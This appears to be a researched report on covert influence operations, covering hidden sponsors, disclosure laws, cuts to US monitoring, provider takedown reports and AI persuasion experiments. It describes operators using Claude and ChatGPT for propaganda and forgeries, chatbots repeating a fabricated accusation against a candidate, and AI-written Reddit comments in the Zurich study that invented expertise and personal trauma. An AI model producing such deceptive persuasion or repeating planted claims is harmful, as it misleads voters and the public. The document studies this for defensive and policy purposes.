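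## Hidden sponsors and the laws that require disclosure

The researchers who worked for the Social Research Center did not know that Russians paid their salaries. Readers of a false front usually know even less about who is behind it, and investigators who identify the operators may still not find out who hired them, as happened with LKM. Sponsors hide by working through an agency, a local outlet or charity, or a real person who already has a following. These arrangements are older than generative AI, and several governments have passed laws that require sponsors or their agents to identify themselves.

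### Agencies and subcontractors

When an agency runs an operation, the contracts, accounts and websites are in the agency's name. Investigators who trace the operation to the agency still need its client records to identify the sponsor, and usually only a court or a government can demand them. If the agency hires subcontractors, each may know only the company that hired it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation, followed money through a chain of companies from Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran unsuccessfully for governor of California, to Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers. Steyer's campaign hired Group Project, a digital strategy firm, which hired Gutsy Media. Greene received $21,500 from Gutsy Media through UnderCurrent, the agency that represents him.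 Reporters could trace the payments because California makes campaigns report what their contractors pay to subcontractors. Candidates for Congress do not have to report this, so a federal filing could have shown only the payment to Group Project.

An agency can also offer work on terms that hide the sponsor from viewers. In June 2026 the marketing agency Activate HQ offered to pay a TikTok user in Michigan for videos about rising prices. When the user asked who was paying, the agency named Majority Forward, a group with links to the Democrats' main Senate fundraising committee. The agency's emails said that the posts would carry no paid-partnership label and would not mention Majority Forward. The group replied that the emails described federal election rules and that it had followed them. It may well be right under the current rules.

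AI lets a small agency do work that once needed a large staff, as LKM did with its 70 newsrooms, but it does not help hide the sponsor's payment.

### A radio station and a borrowed charity

A foreign sponsor that controls a local media outlet can make its messages seem to come from within the country. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, showed that the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic later removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui who produced material for the station every day. It concluded that this user was the local media coordinator for Politology, and assessed that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken control of Politology in late 2023.

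The user supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics. Most praised the Central African government and Wagner or attacked France and the opposition. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude pointed out that the system for scoring employees' articles was politically biased, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

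The operators also obtained airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a course that the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya offers foreign journalists. Russian state material could then reach listeners as ordinary national programming.

Besides broadcasting, the user kept files on opposition politicians, drafted statements for the Russian cultural centre in Bangui, and forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie using original design files. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

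Claude did much of the office work, but the disguise depended on a real station with Central African staff, which Wagner had set up years earlier. The discovery began with a tip to Anthropic from All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed who was involved.

A human rights organisation can lend authority to a sponsor's claims, especially at the United Nations, where accredited organisations may address the Human Rights Council. The operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates took advantage of this. It targeted the Muslim Brotherhood and critics of the UAE's role in Sudan's civil war, where the UAE has long denied arming one side. A single user set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, then published state-written reports under the front's name. The user also used the identity of a Sudanese human rights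 organisation for ghostwritten testimony on Sudan, intended for the council's 62nd session.

The same user paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Claude also helped compile personal files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts who investigate for the Human Rights Council, so discrediting them could weaken trust in their findings.

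Anthropic's account of the result is inconsistent. In its list of trends, Anthropic says that speakers delivered ghostwritten testimony in a live session of the council, but in its description of the case, it says it could not confirm that any testimony or dossier reached the intended audience. It rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the accounts were active on several platforms. AI let one person produce as much as a research department, but the speakers, the money and the good reputation of the copied organisations had to come from elsewhere.

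### Commentators and influencers

Sponsors can reach an existing audience by hiring a popular commentator instead of inventing a persona and waiting for it to gain followers. In the Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly financed and directed a video company in Tennessee. RT sent the company about $9.7 million in less than a year, nearly 90 per cent of its bank deposits. The transfers came from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and one payment of $318,800 was labelled as a purchase of iPhones.

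The commentators were valuable mainly for their existing audiences. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* names the company as Tenet Media and gives the alleged terms of two contracts. One commentator was to receive $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus, and a second commentator was to receive $100,000 for each weekly video. Of the two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor and Elena Afanasyeva used two invented names. After Islamic State claimed responsibility for the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, Afanasyeva asked one of the company's founders to blame Ukraine and the United States.

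Several commentators later said they had not known about the Russian money. The indictment contains only allegations, and both defendants were at large when the Justice Department announced the charges.

Tenet's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, so RT paid about 60 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms. That is thousands of times what Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid for a fake view on X. RT was apparently willing to pay that much to reach real people who trusted the speaker, and AI has not made such speakers much cheaper to hire.

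The best-documented recent payments to influencers are domestic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the 2026 primary for governor of California, Steyer's campaign paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, including $400,000 to one with more than 14 million TikTok followers. A rival candidate, Katie Porter, paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500.

California requires disclosure on paid political posts. Reporters found three TikTok posts for Porter with no disclosure and seven with the disclosure in a hidden section for comments that TikTok considers potentially offensive. One influencer said the campaign had agreed to disclose in the comments because TikTok bans and removes paid political posts. The ban therefore made the payments harder to see. Porter said everything had complied with the law.

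Other payments went to little-known people who posted in large numbers. At least 87 people who were registered with the company SideShift posted videos for one of three Democratic candidates, mostly without mentioning payment. One of them made dozens of videos for Steyer, then complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" from a second account and about prices in Wisconsin from a third. Records show this person lives in Kansas City, Missouri. These accounts worked much like sockpuppets, except that a real person used their own face and voice, with no sign that AI was involved.

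Hiring creators can also be cheap. Group Project at first offered them $10 a video, according to a news item on a California State Senate website. It later offered $1,000 a month and told creators to disclose the payment. The state's campaign watchdog opened an investigation into one influencer who had not disclosed $10,000 from Steyer's campaign. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* reports that the campaign denied breaking the rules. Semafor also found unrelated accounts that had copied pro-Steyer posts to attract clicks, so a repeated message doesn't prove that someone paid for each copy.

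A Kentucky newspaper also revealed what looked like a coordinated group of influencers supporting a Republican Senate candidate. None of them acknowledged being paid. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Dark Money Group’s Efforts* (2026) describes a Republican-led inquiry into Chorus, a programme for liberal influencers. The committee's chairman alleges that Chorus's backers tried to get around campaign finance rules.

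Greene told The New York Times that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. If that is true, he differs from a persona whose opinions a client dictates. But his followers still can't judge how much weight to give a recommendation unless they know he was paid for it.

### Who must disclose what

Disclosure laws differ in whom they bind and in what the public can see. Suppose a foreign trade ministry wants to stop a bill that would restrict its country's exports. It hires a marketing firm in the country considering the bill, and the firm runs 50 personas that pose as local voters. A language model writes the posts, and an employee looks over each one before publishing it.

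In the United States, the firm would have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which covers people who do political or publicity work in the country at the request of a foreign government, party, company or individual. It would also have to file copies of its material with the Justice Department and put a conspicuous statement on it naming the foreign client. These requirements apply whether or not AI wrote the posts. Each of the fifty voters would have to say that they spoke for a foreign ministry, so the firm could not obey the law and keep the disguise that makes the posts persuasive.

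It is less clear whether the act applies if the firm works from abroad, because the act covers activities within the United States. A private exporter might also use the act's exemption for commercial work, but a ministry could not.

Since February 2025, firms that ignore the act have faced a lower risk of criminal charges. On her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring such charges only for "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) points out that spies take information out of a country while influence operations put it in, so the new policy may not cover influence operations. If so, prosecutors might not bring the Tenet case today.

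The policy has not ended all prosecutions. *FARA Enforcement Update*, from the specialist website FARA.us, reports that a jury has since convicted the former congressman David Rivera and notes that an attorney general can withdraw the instruction at any time. Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, may be more interested in the act. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that within a week of Blanche's swearing-in, the department said it was considering a final version of rules it had proposed in January 2025. The rules would clarify how to label digital media but also widen exemptions that companies and law firms use. The department has given no date for the final version.

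The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, tells people in its endorsement guides to disclose payment for recommending a product. A separate FTC rule bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those that AI writes. The 50 personas are arguing about a bill, and the FTC makes an exception for political messages. If they posed instead as satisfied buyers of the ministry's coffee, the firm would risk a penalty for each testimonial. If the Kenyan user who marketed a minister and retail brands with one template had been in the United States, the FTC's rules would have covered only the marketing for the brands.

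Election law doesn't fill this gap. It bans foreigners from spending money to influence American elections, so the ministry could not legally pay the firm to support a candidate. But an American sponsor can pay influencers, and no federal rule requires the influencers to disclose the payment. Weber (2026) notes in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole* that 37 per cent of adults under 30 regularly get news from influencers. The Federal Election Commission has received several proposals for a disclosure rule but has never acted on them.

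Some states have their own disclosure rules. Austin (2026), in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*, counted two, California and Texas, while The New York Times counted four and noted that those states' rules don't apply to federal races. California's watchdog has to seek a court order to force a disclosure, which can take months, so in August 2026 a state legislator was proposing fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Two Democrats had also introduced bills in Congress, though one of them, Mark Takano, conceded that campaigns could still hide payments behind several layers of vendors.

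Sponsored messages can still be effective when they disclose the sponsorship. Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 followers, began a video for Steyer by saying it was an advertisement. Smith told Austin that the video had an effect anyway, and that few followers objected.

California also forbids using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, unless the bot is disclosed. This law would not cover the 50 personas, because a vote by legislators on a bill is not an election, and because the law applies only to accounts that run almost entirely without a person, whereas the firm's employee approves every post. Even where the law applies, it requires disclosing only that the account is a bot, not who paid for it.

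The European Union's regulation on political advertising is more relevant. It covers paid messages in any medium that are designed to influence an election, voting behaviour or the making of laws. Each post would need a label identifying it as political advertising and naming the sponsor, with a link to details such as the amount paid. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising about an election or referendum in the three months before it. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU because of the regulation, but this would not hinder the firm, since it publishes through ordinary accounts and buys nothing from the platforms.

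Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI use, not of sponsorship. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A firm could argue that a check by one of its employees is enough for this exemption. Deepfakes also need a label, but the act defines them partly by their resemblance to existing people, places or events, so an invented face that resembles nobody may not count.

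The article separately requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply. Even with a perfect label, readers would learn that AI was used but not that a ministry sponsored the content.

In the United Kingdom, the firm would have 28 days to register its agreement with the ministry under the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. The scheme covers public communications unless it is reasonably clear that a foreign power is behind them, so it would cover the personas' posts. Agreements with Russia or Iran fall under stricter rules. The scheme applies only to foreign states and their ruling parties, so the firm would not have to register work for a private exporter. The entry would appear in a public register, not on the posts, so a reader would need to know the firm's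 name to look it up.

| Law | Status | Does it cover the 50 personas? | Where would the ministry's name appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARA | In force since 1938; new rules pending | Yes | On each post and in a public register |
| FTC endorsement guides and fake-review rule | Fake-review rule in force since October 2024 | No, unless they promote a product | Nowhere |
| US election law | No federal rule on paid influencers | No, unless they try to influence an election | Nowhere |
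| California's bot law | In force since July 2019 | Probably not | Nowhere |
| EU political advertising regulation | Fully in force since October 2025 | Yes | On each post |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | In force since August 2026, with more time proposed for some providers | Perhaps | Nowhere |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | In force since July 2025 | Yes | In a public register |

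The laws that would expose the ministry all rely on the firm to disclose the ministry's role, and a firm that invents 50 voters is unlikely to do so. These laws mainly give prosecutors an offence to charge once someone has discovered the operation another way.

### Cuts to American monitoring

After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, several US government teams began working to find such operations. The second Trump administration has closed or reduced most of these teams. Bondi's February 2025 instructions also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed information to state officials and social media companies. That month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, put its foreign disinformation staff on leave, according to Michigan Public's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections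 in question under Trump* (2025). ProPublica found that CISA eventually dismissed or transferred all its election specialists. The State Department closed its centre for countering foreign propaganda.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other offices would take over much of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking interference by foreign states.

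Gabbard's office (ODNI) said the centre duplicated the work of two other intelligence offices and that the change would save at least $7 million a year. It also accused the centre and its predecessors of helping the previous administration to suppress free speech. As an example, it cited contact with Twitter, Facebook and Google in October 2020 about a New York Post story on Hunter Biden's laptop. Donald Trump was president then and the centre did not yet exist, so the example is little evidence against the Biden administration, though one can reasonably object to intelligence officials discussing a political news story with platforms.

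The agencies continued to collect intelligence before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In May, ODNI named two officials to lead its work on election threats and said its briefings matched those of earlier election years, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) describes a classified assessment that Congress received in October. The assessment found influence efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea but no attempt to tamper with votes. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, told reporters about it. They also said their access had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of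 midterms* (2026).

The US government told the public much less about election threats than before. Defense One (2026) reported that the government's annual threat assessment for 2026 left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade. In 2024, CISA ran a war room on election day and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent from the 2026 midterms.

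A video that appeared on 20 October, just after early voting began, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. Outside researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had attacked the Democratic ticket with similar videos in 2024. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies stayed online. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to questions, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

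Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that chatbots are most likely to repeat a claim before any authoritative source has rebutted it. A prompt federal statement might have supplied that rebuttal, and it might have carried more weight with Republican voters than a warning from two Democratic politicians.

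Nobody has measured whether the cuts changed any votes, and private researchers identified the Talarico video quickly without federal help. Election officials told KQ2 that states have had more trouble replacing the federal government's ability to combine intelligence from many agencies. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal cooperation with industry had also weakened. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges the government to restore resources for tracking foreign campaigns and to alert technology platforms to what it finds. It also calls on social media and AI companies to look harder for such operations and publish regular reports on them.

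## How far these operations reach and whether they persuade

Nobody knows how many people heard the false accusation against James Talarico from a chatbot, how many believed it, or whether any voted differently because of it. The same gaps exist for other operations. People who see an operation's content may not change their minds, and even if they do, an election or policy may not change. Platforms and AI providers can partly measure how many people saw something. Experiments measure changes of opinion, though usually among volunteers whom researchers pay to focus on the material. Evidence of effects on elections or policy is the scarcest, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the operation.

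### Ratings on the Breakout Scale

The table lists 14 operations that OpenAI and Anthropic rated in 2026, from the lowest category on the Breakout Scale to the highest.

| Category | Operation | Provider | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | Fake accounts and local influencers on X |
| Two | LKM Company's news sites | Anthropic | The network's own sites and X accounts |
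| Two | Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Several platforms, with no sign of uptake by real communities |
| Two | MEK-linked network | Anthropic | The group's own media and amplifier accounts |
| Three | Iranian propaganda institutions | Anthropic | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on several platforms |
| Three | Invented news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | Several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
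| Three | UAE-linked network | Anthropic | Accounts on several platforms |
| Three (low end) | International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Posts with few views, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Three (top end) | Fish Food, linked to Rybar | OpenAI | X and Telegram accounts, many with tens of thousands of followers |
| Four (low end) | Trolling Stone | OpenAI | Regional news sites in Argentina |
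| Four (low end) | No Bell | OpenAI | News sites in several African countries |
| Four | Central African radio operation | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Four | Bogus Bylines | OpenAI | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Five | Dark Clark | OpenAI | The Peruvian and Polish press, and a response from a member of the European Parliament |

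Ten of the 14 cases are in Category Three or higher, which is unusual. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, rose above Category Two, and Johnson writes that few of the campaigns the company has tracked since then have done so. Operators may have become better at spreading their material, but 14 cases are too few to show it, and the table leaves out some weak operations that have no category. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout by the accounts that complained about American data centres.

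The providers also don't apply the scale quite consistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that posted them. The Malaysian platform also spread its material across several platforms without reaching real communities, but Anthropic put it in Category Two. The MEK-linked network had satellite television and shortwave radio, but it received a Category Two rating because the stations belonged to the group. The operation in the Central African Republic also had a station on its own side, Radio Lengo Songo in Bangui, which Wagner had founded, but it received a Category Four rating. One difference is that other local outlets also carried its content.

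The operations in Category Four reached that rating by placing material with existing media. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged leader of a Russian cult, after his arrest in Argentina. OpenAI found that the operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and that most posts drew fewer than ten reactions. No Bell praised Russia's role in Africa, and its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Both operations would have rated lower if news sites had not published their articles. No Bell's articles often carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an invented scholar with a supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found this byline on 53 articles.

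Bogus Bylines offers the clearest comparison, because the same operators used the same model for both articles and social media comments. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The difference came from where the text appeared. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the batch of tweets that Rybar's user had ChatGPT write. Their view counts varied widely, and OpenAI thought the number of followers each account had explained this better than the use of AI did.

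An operation in a high category may still have few readers. The articles in Bogus Bylines often drew few comments or reactions. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but the operation linked to it stayed in Category Three because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. The Russian state-media desks have no rating, although they fed stations and channels with large audiences.

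Dark Clark's rating depends mainly on the story about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera and the school in Lima. The press coverage and the Polish politician's reaction are public, but the evidence that the operators caused them is weaker because it includes their own reports, which were not always reliable. Johnson treats fact-checks and official denials as further signs of success. In March 2026, for example, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. A fact-check or denial shows that journalists or officials thought a claim was worth answering, but not that the public believed it.

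Ratings can also change when new evidence appears. In October 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI acknowledged this in an update. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

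### Operations that nobody counts

The ratings cover only operations that somebody caught. Investigators can't say what share of all operations fail, because they don't know how many they have missed or whether those resemble the ones they found.

Estimates of how often operations succeed could be far off if investigators catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose that 20 out of 100 operations reach a large audience, so the true success rate is 20 per cent. If investigators catch half of the obscure operations but only a tenth of the successful ones, they will find 40 obscure operations and two successful ones, and conclude that about 5 per cent succeed. If they instead catch a tenth of the obscure operations and half of the successful ones, they will find eight obscure operations and ten successful ones, and conclude that about 56 per cent succeed.

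The known cases could understate or overstate how far these operations usually reach. A skilled team may be better than a careless one at both hiding and finding an audience. It may also use open-weight models, in which case no provider sees its prompts. But content that spreads also attracts attention. Anthropic began investigating the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which was already studying the radio station, and OpenAI found No Bell through a lead from Meta. Investigators who follow such tips tend to find operations that are already visible.

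Bans also make the figures harder to interpret. Anthropic says it often sees an operation while people are still building it, and that in several cases it acted before the operation had an audience. The Malaysian platform's news site was a few months old when Anthropic reported on it. We can infer little from a low rating about how far such an operation would have spread. Some of the others ran long enough for us to judge their reach. LKM's network, for example, had already published thousands of articles and drawn little response.

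Social media platforms also remove accounts, sometimes faster than an AI provider can. The Chinese campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days, according to a report that one of its participants asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign with no more than four views and a meme with 108, but could not see what the platforms had already deleted. The same person wrote that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments. Operators have a motive to exaggerate their results to their superiors, so such a low figure is more believable than a high one would be.

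### The Talarico video

The October 2026 video accusing Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas, had a much larger initial audience than most of the operations in the table. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The video was probably AI-generated. The network analysis company Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516, which specialises in fake whistleblowers and made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

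The number of views is a poor measure of the effect on the election. It does not show how many viewers lived in Texas, how many had already voted, or how many watched long enough to hear the accusation. It may also include automated views. At the price that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found on X, an operator could buy 850,000 fake views for about €55. There is no evidence that Storm-1516 did this.

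The accusation could also reach people who never saw the video. In a test the next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot were all repeating it. A chatbot's answer does not show that the claim began with an anonymous account. The AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter, which made the claim look better supported than it did in the original post. NewsGuard's test did not measure how many voters asked the question.

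### Planted claims and missing sources

Operators may plant false claims online so that chatbots will find them, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming". But chatbots may also repeat a false claim because its subject is a data void, meaning that reliable information about it is scarce.

The best evidence for deliberate seeding comes from a July 2026 report by the British think tank Demos. According to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), the laboratory CASM Technology found that Russian operators had targeted chatbots rather than traditional search engines. The chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

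In a smaller test of four chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues concluded instead that missing information explained the problem better than manipulation did. Only about 5 per cent of the answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, mostly in response to questions that few other sources covered. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the error rate depends heavily on the questions. A tester who asks about obscure claims that only propagandists have discussed will find many more errors than one who asks general questions about the war in Ukraine.

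Seeding and data voids also work together, because an operator who publishes thousands of pages about an obscure subject may have no competition, whereas pages about a well-covered subject have to compete with newspapers. If seeding were the main cause of chatbots' errors, the errors should also appear on well-covered subjects and persist after reliable sources publish corrections. If data voids were the main cause, the errors should fade as corrections appear.

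The Talarico case looks more like a data void. The claim was new, the chatbots repeated it within a day, and AI Overview did not cite planted pages. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them. Either way, the operators created the void by inventing the accusation, so for some hours their account was the only one. They could get this advantage again with any new accusation, without knowing how chatbots choose their sources.

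A company can block a known network of propaganda sites, but this will not help with an invented story that appears on ordinary social media. For such stories, Brandt recommends that chatbots warn users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do. News organisations have blocked AI companies from copying their sites for copyright reasons, which makes the problem harder because state media and propaganda sites then make up a larger share of what a chatbot can read. In September, a month before the video appeared, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

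### What persuasion experiments have found

Experiments can measure persuasion more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message or talk to a model, then compare their opinions with those of a control group.

In an early study of 8,221 Americans, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested whether AI could imitate existing propaganda. About 24 per cent of those who read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 44 per cent of those who read an article by GPT-3, a 2020 model, and 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.

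*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on ordinary political argument, with 4,829 participants in total. Participants read short messages about policies such as a carbon tax, a ban on assault weapons and paid parental leave. Messages from a language model moved opinion by a few points on a 0-to-100 scale, about as much as messages written by members of the public. Participants gave their opinions soon after reading, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasted.

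*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message of 200 words. A model that the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

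A month after talking to the model GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. With such training, a small open-weight model could match GPT-4o, so an operator would not need an account with a leading provider. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. This also made the models less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the claims by the most persuasive version were wrong, though a covert operator might not care.

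Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, adding less than a point. This casts doubt on a main selling point of companies such as GoLaxy, which proposed a persona for each target. An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, had found a larger benefit when GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and other details. The later study tested far more people and issues, so its result deserves more weight. Neither experiment tested the kind of profile an intelligence service could compile from private messages.

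Candidates are usually harder to promote than policies, because voters already have opinions about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI model could change support for candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effect was small, but several times larger than the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier presidential elections.

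### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike these participants, did not know they were in a study. They chose ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model ranked them in a tournament. The researchers' software then posted the winner after a random delay, from an account that appeared to belong to a person. Some replies used only the original post. Others also used the writer's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the writer's earlier posts. A third group came from a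 version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past replies that won deltas.

In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human replies. The success rate was about 18 per cent for replies that used personal information, 17 per cent for those that did not, and 9 per cent for the specially trained model, compared with roughly 3 per cent for people. Personal information added very little, which agrees with the result in *Science*.

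The comparison with human replies is less convincing. Those replies came from whoever chose to comment, and many commenters may have spent little time on them, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The forum's users also ask for counterarguments and agree to consider them. A delta means that someone acknowledged a change of view, which may be slight, and the researchers did not check whether it lasted.

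The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, users objected that the researchers had deceived and profiled them without consent. Some of the researchers' accounts had claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the draft paper disappeared from the internet.

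The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that society needed to know how well such persuasion works. They also said they had reviewed the comments before posting them to prevent harm. People do behave differently when they know they are being tested, but the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had no chance to weigh the value of the research against the use of their personal data. The same features made the experiment both realistic and objectionable, so other researchers are unlikely to repeat it.

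Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, and recorded the tactics in each.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Agreeing or conceding a point | 72.6% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
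| Referring to the other person's identity or background | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or nationality | 42.9% |
| Claiming formal credentials | 3.9% |

At least 65 per cent of the AI comments combined criticism with some agreement. Few included a claim to hold a degree, and far more included an invented experience, which other users cannot check. Compared with human replies on the same forum, the AI comments contained more claims to authority, relied more on outside sources and were more confrontational.

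Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that telling readers an AI wrote a comment is not enough, and that auditors should also examine how AI systems make themselves credible. They cannot determine which tactics worked, because they studied the text of the comments without linking it to the deltas. The released archive also doesn't identify which model wrote each comment, so readers cannot check the differences between the three methods.

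### Why a survey effect shrinks in a feed

Participants in a paid survey read the message because the researchers have paid them to. Social media users can scroll past it. If they do read it, they also see replies, opposing posts and news from other sources. The average effect on everyone who has a post on their screen is therefore much smaller than the effect on survey participants. As a rough formula,

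average lasting effect = share who read the post × effect on readers × share of the effect that lasts.

If 1 per cent of the people who scroll past a post read it properly, it moves those readers by three points out of 100, and 40 per cent of the change remains after a month, then the average lasting effect is 0.012 points (0.01 × 3 × 0.4). The 1 per cent figure is an assumption and may be too high, since only about one view in a thousand led to a like when Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran advertisements through purchased accounts.

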